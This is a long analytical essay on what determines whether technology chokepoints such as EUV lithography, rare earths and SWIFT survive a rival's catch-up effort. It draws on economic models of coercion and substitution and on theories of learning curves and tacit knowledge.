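# What Predicts Whether a Technology Chokepoint Survives a Rival's Attempt to Catch Up

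## What a technology chokepoint is and what counts as survival

A technology chokepoint is a point in a supply network that one supplier or a small allied group controls and that others cannot bypass in the short term. Whoever controls it can refuse to sell or set conditions on sales. This power is called supply-side leverage, and it is measured by how much a cut-off would harm the buyer. A country facing a chokepoint usually attempts catch-up, a deliberate effort to produce the denied technology or an acceptable substitute. Some of these efforts have worked within a few years, while others have used decades of funding and left the buyer still dependent. Governments on both sides have to guess how long a chokepoint will last when they decide on export controls and subsidies.

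The standard example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called photolithography, and they use EUV light for the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines at commercial scale. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), puts sales of the most advanced systems at about 40 a year and the starting price at roughly $220 million each. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon might have competed but dropped out. A newcomer would have to recreate the lasers, optics, vacuum systems and precision mechanics, and make them run together almost without fault. Under American pressure, the Dutch government does not let ASML sell these machines to China.

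Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three tests for a chokepoint: one country or a close coalition dominates the market, buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term, and a cut-off hurts the target far more than the supplier. A large market share is therefore not enough. Medical masks failed the second test. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and shelves emptied when Beijing curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Wafer handlers, the tools that move silicon wafers around a chip plant, may fail the same test. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Japan's share of that market at 88 percent, but the tool is relatively simple and firms in five other countries, including China, already make it.

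Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, pass all three tests. China refines about 90 percent of them and earned roughly $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting them and magnets made from them. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the United States would still lose far more than China.

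### Hubs, surveillance and denial

Most current thinking about chokepoints starts from *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. It argues against the view that globalization spreads power around. The paper points out that economic networks tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, where the users and cost savings are. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and states later discover that they can use them.

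A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the orders.

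Their main case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury compelled SWIFT to hand over transaction data. In 2012 American and European sanctions forced it to disconnect Iranian banks, and getting them reconnected became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations. Much of the internet's traffic also runs through American companies, which gave Washington the jurisdiction both to monitor it and to cut other countries off. The National Security Agency used this position heavily for surveillance, but Washington lacked the legal tools and institutions to cut countries off, and had little wish to do so.

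Farrell and Newman call their two cases a "plausibility probe," and they exclude markets, such as oil, that have no single point of control. Their hubs also differ from a product like ASML's. Banks use SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a chipmaker buys an EUV machine for what it does and would buy a rival's if it worked as well for less. Their theory explains who can exploit a chokepoint, but it explains much less about how long one lasts when it is protected by the difficulty of making a product.

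### Three meanings of survival

A chokepoint can survive a cut-off in three senses. Denial survives if the rival still cannot buy, smuggle or build the item. The supplier's lead survives if the rival's substitute is still worse or more expensive. Leverage survives if the supplier can still extract concessions by threatening to withhold the item.

Suppose a supplier sells a component for 100, and its rival can make an equivalent for 300. Buying from the supplier saves the rival 200 a unit, so the rival would give up at most that much, in money or policy concessions, to keep buying. If the rival later cuts its own cost to 150, access is worth only 50. The supplier still leads comfortably, but it has lost three-quarters of its leverage. This loss is erosion, and it can happen even if the rival's substitute never matches the original.

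The supplier also loses money when it cuts off a rival. Suppose it earns a profit of 60 on each unit, and the component is worth 1,000 to a rival that has no other way to get it.

| Rival's own version | Access is worth up to | Supplier's lost profit | Denial | Lead | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 60 | holds | holds | very strong |
| Costs 300 | 200 | 60 | gone | holds | strong |
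| Costs 150 | 50 | 60 | gone | holds | weak |
| Costs 100 | 0 | 60 | gone | gone | none |

In the third row, a cut-off hurts the supplier more than the rival, and a rival that knows this has little reason to give way. A government may still impose the cut-off, since the company bears the lost profit. ASML could suffer such losses, as it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Those sales are of older-generation deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

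It can be hard to establish even whether a rival has been denied a technology. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that in June 2026 American officials suspected an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML called impossible. Liu (2026) notes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the rumor was ridiculed. Liu worried that Chinese chipmakers can make only limited progress on older equipment if they remain unable to get EUV machines and access to DUV tightens.

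The ballpoint pen shows that a foreign lead can persist even after a rival learns to make the product. China had long imported the tiny steel balls in pen tips, and in 2011 its science ministry set out to replace them. According to the newsletter a/symmetric, a state-owned steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. But Chinese pen makers were reluctant to use the new balls, which worked badly with the Swiss machine tools in their factories and the Japanese and German inks they bought. China reportedly still imports about 80 percent of its supply. Nobody was withholding pen tips, so no leverage was at stake in this case.

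China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 are the best recent example of leverage at full strength. Fishman reports that within weeks Ford had temporarily closed a car factory because it lacked magnets, and that Washington scaled back its tariffs in exchange for a suspension of the controls. When Beijing threatened wider restrictions later that year, the United States withdrew a new export rule and began to relax its limits on Nvidia's advanced AI chips. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell sees this period as a reversal in which the United States, after two decades of using chokepoints on others, was having them used against it.

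Concessions are a noisy measure of leverage, though. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that severe American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela under the first Trump administration won no concessions. In Drezner's view, control of a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. A target may accept the harm rather than concede. This is a good reason to measure leverage by the harm a cut-off would cause and to treat concessions as partial evidence of it.

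Which meaning of survival matters depends on what the supplier wants. Fishman separates measures meant to weaken an adversary from measures meant to change its behavior. American controls on chip sales to China were mostly meant to weaken it, by keeping the American lead as large as possible, and by that standard they succeed if China's substitute works badly. A government that wants to bargain needs the buyer to stay dependent and to believe that supply will continue if it complies. The two aims conflict, because a supplier that has already stopped selling can no longer threaten to stop and can only offer to resume.

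### Seven candidate factors

Capital intensity is how much a producer must spend on plant and equipment before any useful output appears. High capital intensity should help a chokepoint last, since few rivals can afford to enter and building takes time. Drezner argues that, in general, technologies with massive fixed costs are less open to disruption. Fishman's contrast between masks and rare earths fits this, since a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. Evidence that rivals broke expensive chokepoints as quickly as cheap ones would count against the claim. The pen tip already fits it poorly, because 60 million yuan is a trivial sum for a state and the imports continued anyway.

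A learning curve is the fall in unit cost or defects as a producer's cumulative output grows. Where the curve is deep, a newcomer starts with high costs and many failures that the incumbent overcame long ago, so depth should favor the supplier. In the invented example, the learning curve determines how long the rival takes to get from 300 to 150. A latecomer that matched the leader's costs after making a small fraction of the leader's output would be evidence against the idea that depth favors the supplier.

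A chokepoint should survive longer when its suppliers are fewer and more united, and leverage rises steeply as a group approaches monopoly. But agreement among allies can weaken. CoCom was the Western body that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's list of controls grew over time, that enforcement weakened and allies had more reason to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies regardless. SWIFT is a partial counterexample, because in 2018 it dropped key Iranian institutions under American threats even though the European Union opposed cutting Iran off again. Cohesion would deserve little weight if chokepoints with divided suppliers generally lasted as long as those with united ones.

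System integration is the work of making many demanding parts function together as one product. Ecosystem complements are the software, suppliers, services and trained users outside the product, without which it is worth much less. Both should protect an incumbent, because a rival that copies one part still lacks the rest. ASML's machines depend on system integration, while the Chinese pen tip failed for lack of complements. It would count against integration as a protection if a rival bought or copied the components and soon had a reliable machine, and against complements if buyers took up a substitute in large numbers while its software and services were still limited.

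In a 2024 chapter for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Dallas argues that chokepoints in chip design software and equipment work only if the supply chain is linear and China needs the final product for its strategic ends. A technology that is hard to copy gives much less protection than it seems to if the rival can reach its goal another way.

The rival's resources should make a chokepoint less likely to survive. They include money, engineers, a home market big enough to practice on, and absorptive capacity, which is the ability to understand, use and spread technology from outside. They also include motivation, which export controls can increase. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that restricting a technology gives the target a reason to replace it, and cites Huawei's removal of Qualcomm chips from its Mate 60 Pro phone. In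 October 2026, ASML's finance chief predicted the same effect from a bill in the US Congress to restrict DUV sales further. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Fishman, who wants Washington to keep using its chokepoints, accepts that each use pushes other countries to insulate themselves. If rich and determined rivals did no better than poor ones, resources would not be a useful predictor.

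The last factor is how fast the frontier moves, and its effect is disputed. A fast-moving frontier should help the supplier, since by the time a rival reproduces today's product in five years, customers will have moved on. Drezner argues nearly the reverse, that a chokepoint is more fragile the more open its sector is to disruptive innovation. Both can be right if they are about different kinds of change. Steady improvement along one technical path favors the firm already on it, while a change of path lets a rival avoid having to reproduce the hardest part of the old technology. Germany hoped to do this before the First World War, when it developed wireless in response to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables. The claim about steady improvement is the one worth testing, and it would be weakened if a rival closed the gap while the leader was still improving quickly along the old path.

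### Few cases and too much hindsight

Seven factors, each rated only high or low, can combine in 128 ways. There are far fewer well-documented chokepoints than that, and the factors tend to be high or low together. EUV lithography is expensive, hard to learn, tightly integrated and controlled by one firm, so we cannot tell from it which of these traits made the chokepoint last. Cases where some factors are high and others low are more informative, even when the product is as ordinary as a pen tip.

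The known cases are also a biased sample. A chokepoint is tested when someone uses it, and Drezner suggests that states hesitate to use the ones they think are fragile. If so, the record contains too many durable chokepoints and too few that would have collapsed at once. Some of the most important cases are also unfinished. China could not buy or build a commercial EUV machine in early 2026, but it is too early to say whether that chokepoint will survive.

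Hindsight is the worse problem, because a list of seven factors is long enough to supply a reason for any result. If China is mass-producing chips on its own EUV machines in 2032, commentators will say that a huge state budget and a deep pool of engineers made this inevitable. Otherwise, they will say that no budget can buy decades of integration experience. The facts behind both explanations are already available today.

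Sim and colleagues criticize much of the literature on economic coercion as "descriptive or retrospective," a problem their own method partly addresses. They rate a dependency from 1 to 5 on each of twelve indicators, which separate questions that are often conflated, such as whether a substitute exists, how long replacement would take and what switching would cost. Each score has a fixed description, which analysts may not redefine to suit the case. The scores still depend on judgment, and they are meant to help governments set priorities, not to forecast survival. But the same discipline would help a forecaster, who would need to fix the scores, the date and the definition of survival before anyone knows the outcome.

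## Economic models of supplier power and substitution

Economists have begun to calculate supply-side leverage from trade data. The fullest attempt, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), models a dominant country, or hegemon, that threatens to cut foreign firms off from something it supplies. The model explains where this leverage comes from and why targets try to escape it, but it is much less informative about how long an escape takes.

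### How a threat works

The model has three stages. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies that steer what its own firms buy and cannot be changed afterwards. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can keep its access in return for a payment or another concession, such as dropping a rival's product, or it can refuse and lose access. Production then goes ahead on the terms the firms have accepted.

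A firm accepts the hegemon's demands if complying costs it less than losing access. Suppose a bank earns 100 with the hegemon's payment system and 60 without it. The hegemon can then demand concessions worth up to 40. Clayton and colleagues call the 100 the bank's inside option and the 60 its outside option, and the gap between them is the hegemon's power. The hegemon can widen the gap by making its own system more valuable or the alternatives worse.

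Economies of scale improve the dominant system and weaken its alternatives. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, so each bank that moves to the global system improves that system and leaves the national one smaller. This makes a single global system efficient, but it also leaves its members with a poor fallback. In the model, the hegemon presses foreign banks to use its system more, and their national ones less, than would be efficient. It may also sell its exports cheaply for the same reason. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China can gain power by subsidizing manufactured exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own factories. This logic implies that a supplier should charge less than the monopoly price if it wants its chokepoint to last.

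### Why targets insulate themselves, and overdo it

A government that expects threats has a reason to ban the global system before they come. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the whole gap, leaving the bank with 60 however good the global system is. If the government instead moves every bank onto a national system, which improves with use, each bank earns 75. That is less than the 100 it would earn with free access, but more than it keeps under threat. Every country in the simple model makes this choice, so the hegemon loses all its foreign users and has no power left.

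Each departure also makes the global system less useful to the countries that stay, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop." Each government ignores the damage it does to the others, so together they give up more trade than their security requires. In the simple model, all of them would have been better off with no hegemon and no need for defenses.

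Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the hegemon taking everything it can. If the hegemon can bind itself to take only a small share, other countries keep using its system and both sides gain. Clayton and colleagues interpret postwar institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as promises by a powerful country not to exploit its position too far. Their general model, which has many industries, predicts only a tendency toward fragmentation. In that model, governments also have no reason to intervene in an industry unless what happens there affects other firms through scale economies or prices.

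### Why the last few percent of supply matter most

The key number in their measure of power is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. An elasticity of 3 means that if one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about 3 percent relative to the others. Call this number s, and let c be the share of a country's imports of some input that the hegemon controls. If s is above 1, a cut-off multiplies the cost of the imported input by

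(1 − c)^(−1/(s − 1)).

The remaining suppliers charge the same prices as before, but the cost rises because their products are imperfect replacements, so the buyer needs more of them to do the same job. When s is 3, the cost multiplier is one divided by the square root of the share of supply that remains. Losing half the supply raises the cost to 1.4 times its old level, losing 90 percent to 3.2 times, and losing 99 percent to 10 times. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

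| Share of imports cut off | Cost multiplier, s = 2 | Cost multiplier, s = 3 | Cost multiplier, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

A large rise in the cost of one input can still cause only a modest loss overall. If s is 3 and the paper's other settings are unchanged, a firm that spends 5 percent of its costs on the input and imports all of it loses about 21 percent of its profits when the hegemon withdraws 90 percent of the imports. If domestic suppliers had been providing half of the input, the firm would lose about 9 percent.

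Clayton and colleagues applied the full measure to trade data for 2019. Almost all of China's power came from goods, while finance was an important source of American power, especially when allies joined. The United States and its allies often supplied more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services. These services are also hard to replace. The paper uses an elasticity of 1.78 for finance, against 6 for goods, and a 90 percent cut-off at 1.78 multiplies costs by 19. This multiplier is sensitive to the elasticity, which Clayton and colleagues call notoriously difficult to estimate. Raising the elasticity from 1.78 to 2 lowers the multiplier to 10.

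The formula also gives a reason to expect chokepoints to be stronger when suppliers are few and united. With ten foreign suppliers of equal size and s at 3, one that cuts off a buyer alone raises the buyer's costs by about 5 percent. Five acting together raise them by 41 percent, and nine by 216 percent. If the tenth joins, no foreign source remains and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Each new member adds more to the buyer's costs than the one before, so a complete coalition is weakened most by its first defection. The estimates for the American coalition assume that it stays united, which the history of CoCom gives reason to doubt.

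### Can a 10 percent alternative be enough?

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that an alternative provider with even 10 percent of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's pressure. A country that depends on the hegemon for 95 percent of an input has almost no alternative, whereas at 85 percent it has a real one. The three economists therefore think that China's share of global financial services, though tiny, should not reassure American officials about US power, as it often does. Growth of a Chinese alternative from 1 to 10 percent would reduce that power more than later gains would. In the table's middle column, that first step reduces the multiplier from 10 to 3.2, while the next ten points reduce it only to 2.2.

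Fishman wants Washington to apply the same reasoning to China's hold on rare earths, by diversifying "just enough to break Beijing's monopoly." China is already doing something similar in finance. CIPS, its renminbi payment system, began in 2015 and now has about 1,700 institutions. That is far fewer than SWIFT has, but Fishman thinks China wants a backup it could expand in a crisis, and doesn't need to replace the dollar.

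Russia is the main evidence that small alternatives work. After the 2014 sanctions, it developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones, and Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It probably did help, but the case is a weak test because Russia also kept an important source of income, whatever its banks could do. Fishman points out that the Biden administration held back from aggressive sanctions on Russian oil in 2022.

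The 10 percent argument also requires the buyer to be small compared with the market, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the buyer more at their old prices. A supplier with a tenth of the world market might manage that for Vietnam, but it could hardly do so for China. The supplier must also make something the buyer can use. A firm that has 10 percent of all chip sales but makes only old chips is little help to a customer that needs the most advanced ones. For a large rival at the technological frontier, a small alternative supplier still weakens the chokepoint, but by much less than the table implies.

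### What makes an input hard to replace

Estimates of supplier power depend heavily on how broadly one defines an input. The 2019 estimates put all goods and nonfinancial services into one category, which Clayton and colleagues acknowledge can hide a high Chinese share of something narrower, such as rare earths. ASML has the entire market for EUV machines but a smaller share of the market for all lithography machines, so a forecaster could make it look like a monopolist or merely a leader by choosing one category or the other.

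The political scientist Claas Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, argues for analyzing individual products, because the same firm may sell one that nobody can replace and another that buyers can get anywhere. Mertens identifies four sources of chokepoints: international network effects, technological advantages, localized raw materials, and dominant buyers (monopsonies). In the first three, a seller can threaten to withhold something, but a dominant buyer threatens to stop purchasing, so Clayton and colleagues' formula for lost inputs does not cover the fourth.

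Mertens (2026) later renamed the categories platforms, know-how, fixed capital and market access. The shift from raw materials to fixed capital suits rare earths, since much of China's advantage lies in its refineries. It also matters for survival, because a country can dig a new mine only where there is ore, but it can build a refinery almost anywhere if it is willing to pay and wait. Mertens also argues in *Research* that a chokepoint's type shows how buyers can escape it, if they can at all. That is a plausible basis for forecasting. For instance, users of a platform have to move together, while a country short of know-how has to learn. But sorting chokepoints by type does not establish how quickly buyers can escape each one.

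Fishman's three tests overlap with the formula. A dominant market share corresponds to a high c, and a lack of short-term substitutes to a low s. Tariffs show why dominance has to be close to complete. The United States, the world's largest importer, takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to almost everyone else. Tariffs sharply reduced U.S. imports from Brazil and China in 2025, but both countries had record total exports that year.

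The formula omits his third test, that a cut-off must hurt the target far more than the supplier. A 25 percent tariff would hurt Canada, which sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States and could not quickly redirect them, but one economist estimated that it would also cost American households about $700 each. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1 percent. Such restraint never arises in Clayton and colleagues' model, because the hegemon threatens firms one at a time, and losing one tiny customer would cost it nothing.

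### Pressing companies or governments

If Washington wants to keep lithography machines out of China, it can pressure ASML or the Dutch government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* which target is better for the hegemon. The answer depends on two effects, which an invented example can separate.

Suppose a small country's carmakers earn 100 from an American input they cannot replace. Its phone companies earn 20 from another American input and 60 from Chinese network equipment, which Washington wants them to abandon. Threatening the phone companies achieves little, because they would lose 20 by refusing and 60 by complying. Threatening the government with a cut-off of both industries works, because refusing would cost the country 120, twice the cost of complying. Washington can therefore use the carmakers' dependence on the American input to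 change what the phone companies buy.

Now suppose the Chinese equipment is worth only 15 to a phone company if no other company in the country uses it. Once the others have given up the Chinese equipment, each company prefers to keep the American input, which is worth 20. They all comply, and together they give up 60 to protect 20. A government would foresee this, so Washington does better by approaching the companies separately. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon prefers to press firms when the rival product gains a lot from wide use, and the government when it regards that product as especially harmful.

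Third countries can affect whether a chokepoint survives, because a rival's substitute may need foreign customers before it becomes good or cheap enough to matter, and the supplier can try to keep those customers away. The United States did this when it pressed European governments and firms to drop Huawei's 5G equipment, which made the technology less attractive even in places that Washington could not pressure. The paper's comparison favors pressuring firms, however, because Clayton and colleagues assume that the target's government does nothing to protect its companies beforehand. They warn that this assumption is "not innocuous," and they leave open how a group of countries such as the European Union would bargain if it acted as one.

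### Substitution takes time

Immediately after a cut-off, the damage can be far worse than the cost formula implies. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares the losses before and after an economy adjusts, using the example of a 5 percent shock to the supply of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. In the long run, producers adjust and the loss is about 5 percent of what buyers spent on the chips, or $25 billion. In the short run, manufacturers without chips cannot finish the products that need them, so the world loses 5 percent of all the final goods that depend on the chips. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

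In Elliott and Jackson's model, suppliers, prices, jobs and production methods are fixed at first. Prices then adjust, so scarce parts go where they are most valuable. Later, workers move between industries, and eventually firms change how they make things. Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that over a single quarter, losing one input makes the others less useful, while over a year firms can begin to replace it. They measure one country's power over another by the damage it can do per unit of damage to itself, which captures the asymmetry in Fishman's third test. By this measure, China's rare-earth industry gives it a lot of power because the industry is small at home but supplies very valuable production abroad.

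The cost formula can roughly show how costs change after the initial shock. Suppose a country loses 90 percent of its imports of some input, and the elasticity s rises over several years through the hypothetical values 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. The cost multiplier falls from 100 to 10, then to 3.2 and 1.6. The supplier has lost most of its leverage, although its market share in the rest of the world may not have changed. Elliott and Jackson warn that a low elasticity is a poor approximation of the very short run, when prices cannot adjust and factories stand idle.

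A forecaster most needs to know how quickly s rises, and neither model explains it. Clayton and colleagues let a firm choose again among existing inputs after a cut-off, but they assume that no country can build a new financial system in the meantime, and they leave "time to build" to future research. Elliott and Jackson let firms change their production methods in the longest run, but only by choosing from a list fixed in advance. Neither model allows for a firm spending ten years learning to make a machine, or for extra money shortening that time.

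Two inputs with the same c and s today will therefore look equally strong, even if a rival could replace one in a year and the other in twenty. If c was about three-quarters and s was 2 for the masks that America bought from China in 2020, losing them would have quadrupled the cost of imports, but the calculation would not have shown how soon American factories could fill the gap. Capital intensity, learning curves and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down, affect the result only through the market shares and elasticities they have already produced. The models can help estimate current leverage and find where a little diversification would reduce it most, but they cannot predict when a chokepoint will end.

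These models are also better suited to explaining bargaining than denial. In Clayton and colleagues' model, firms accept the hegemon's offer and it never has to carry out its threat, whereas American chip controls actually cut off supply. Predicting whether a government will bargain, deny or back down requires knowing what it wants. In *Comment*, a response to Clayton and colleagues' survey of the field, the political economist Frieden (2026) doubts that anyone can know this. He argues that governments act strategically, so their behavior does not reveal their goals, which may be "effectively unknowable."

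Frieden would use domestic politics to explain whether a threat works. A threat works only if it changes the pressures on the target's government, and harm to the whole economy may not affect the people who can block a concession. Restrictions also face opposition within the supplier country, because the goods a rival most needs are often very profitable to sell. A chokepoint may therefore become harder to use well before anyone has built a substitute.

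A more serious problem for forecasting, which Frieden raises in an endnote, is that the ease of substitution may depend on the conflict itself. His examples are from Nazi Germany, which he says developed polyurethane to replace rubber and methadone to replace opium. Economists estimate elasticities mostly from ordinary trade, in which buyers respond to modest price changes and have little reason to invent substitutes. If a cut-off leads a government to fund new substitutes, those estimates will understate how replaceable the input eventually becomes. The error is likely to be largest for a rival with plenty of money and engineers.

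## Theories of why advanced production is hard to copy

How long a buyer takes to build a substitute depends largely on what makes the product hard to produce. A newcomer may lack practice, get a few of the many delicate steps wrong, or have the designs without understanding them. More money shortens some of these delays but barely affects others.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law. If the first unit costs C and every doubling cuts unit cost by a fraction r, the nth unit costs

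C × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r).

At a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, and the exponent b is about 0.32. If a leader has made 1,024 units and a rival has made 32, the leader is five doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8^5, or about a third, of the rival's.

A rival with a threefold cost disadvantage can close much of the gap early, because its costs fall fastest at the start. If it makes another 992 units, which brings it to the leader's present total, its average cost over that run is about 38 percent above the leader's present cost. A government could cover the difference with a subsidy. The leader will improve in the meantime, but more slowly, because its next doubling takes another 1,024 units. If both firms make 1,000 units a year, the rival's costs are 24 percent higher than the leader's after one year and 6 percent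 higher after five. The rival's main difficulty is selling 1,000 units a year when customers can buy the same thing for a third of the price. A cut-off helps the rival here, because it leaves domestic customers with nobody else to buy from.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning in memory chips using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Firms keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms compete. Unit costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of experience, and by between 10 and 27 percent in individual generations. Costs fell because firms learned to raise their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. As much as 90 percent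 of a new chip's early output could be defective, and practice could reduce that to under 10 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of the DRAM industry, found weaker learning effects after allowing for firms that make several products at once, and found that firms learn most at the beginning of a product's life.

Firms also learned from each other. A firm learned about three times as much from an extra unit of its own output as from an extra unit made by another firm. But the rest of the world usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so in total a firm learned more from others' production than from its own. National borders made no measurable difference to how much firms learned from each other. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, though many Americans then believed they did.

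In the earlier example, if each unit made by another firm counts for 0.3 of a firm's own, these spillovers give the rival the equivalent of 339 units of experience instead of 32, and the leader's unit cost is 70 percent of the rival's instead of 33 percent. Isolating a rival from the rest of the industry could therefore matter as much as refusing to sell it the product. But Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge passed between firms. It may have spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs, or engineers trading tips, and export controls would stop some of these more easily than others.

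Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM chips helped meaningfully with the next in only two of seven generations. Seven firms that had never made DRAMs entered the market with the 64K chip, while five left. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, a latecomer could skip the old product and start on the new one at almost the same time as everyone else. This counts against the idea that a fast-moving frontier protects the leader. But the firms in the sample came from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe and could buy the latest equipment without facing an embargo, whereas a rival that has to build its own equipment does not get a fresh start with each generation.

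### Small errors in long processes

Suppose that making a product takes 1,000 steps, that a fault at any step ruins it, and that faults occur independently. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the share of products without a fault is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99 percent raises that share to 90 percent.

| Success rate of each step | Good output after 1,000 steps |
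|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

A producer that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time makes almost nothing it can sell. If it cuts its errors by four-fifths, raising that rate to 99.9 percent, more than a third of its output is good. Outsiders who judge a catch-up effort by its output may therefore see years of failure followed by abrupt success, even if the engineers improved steadily throughout. At 99.9 percent, perfecting a single step raises good output by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, so the producer has to improve hundreds of steps. The table exaggerates the problem, because real factories catch and repair some faults and designers include spare parts and circuits.

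System integration adds another difficulty, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail together. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other from about 45,000 to about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

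Tolerances have also shrunk. A stealth aircraft avoids radar mainly through its shape and coating, and three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect. The F-22 stealth fighter needs 1.7 million lines of software. In a War on the Rocks article, Gilli and Gilli use an illustrative rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which would leave the F-22's programmers about 10,000 defects to find. A rival that stole the finished code would avoid many of these, but it would have to find new ones when it adapted the code to its own engines and sensors.

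### What blueprints leave out

Fogbank is the code name of a material in American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and by the time it needed more, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Several attempts to reproduce it failed, and according to Gilli and Gilli, succeeding took ten years and more than $90 million.

Advanced production can be hard to copy because it depends on tacit knowledge. Engineers choose among designs, materials and methods partly by judgment, and someone with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. They also learn from many failed attempts that nobody writes up. A blueprint records their final choices but may not show which details matter. For example, the weight of a fastener or the chemistry of a rubber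 valve can determine whether a weapon works.

Much of this knowledge is spread across groups of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, so a country that hires one of them gets only a small part of what they knew together. Gilli and Gilli also doubted that computers could supply the rest, because they thought artificial intelligence could complement human intuition but not replace it. They based that judgment on systems far weaker than those of 2026.

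Know-how can be transferred when both sides want to share it. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared their problems with the same memory chip, and that yields rose at both. Documents alone helped the Soviet Union much less. A spy ring gave it information on how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use it. A determined government may be able to buy or smuggle a missing tool, but it can't get ten years of practice that way, although it can build up its own experience by making the same mistakes.

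### When a state can simply pay

High capital intensity deters companies more reliably than it deters governments. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion and earns $2 billion a year above its running costs. If a new generation of products makes it obsolete after four years, its owners lose $2 billion even before interest, so no sensible company will build it. But a government may accept that loss in return for a secure supply. The United States or China could sustain such losses repeatedly, though a small country would struggle to.

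Buying foreign technology works best when everything the rival lacks is for sale. In 1905 Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships. It bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. The same approach did much less for Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, although it was by then far richer and a leader in high technology. After decades of working with American arms makers, Japan based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16C, but the F-2 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much to produce.

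Money is less useful when suppliers refuse to sell essential equipment, such as EUV lithography machines, or when engineers need the results of one test before they can design the next. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft, and an engine still exploded in a ground test in 2015. A larger budget could have paid for more test stands and several designs at once, but it couldn't have given engineers ten years of flying experience in five years.

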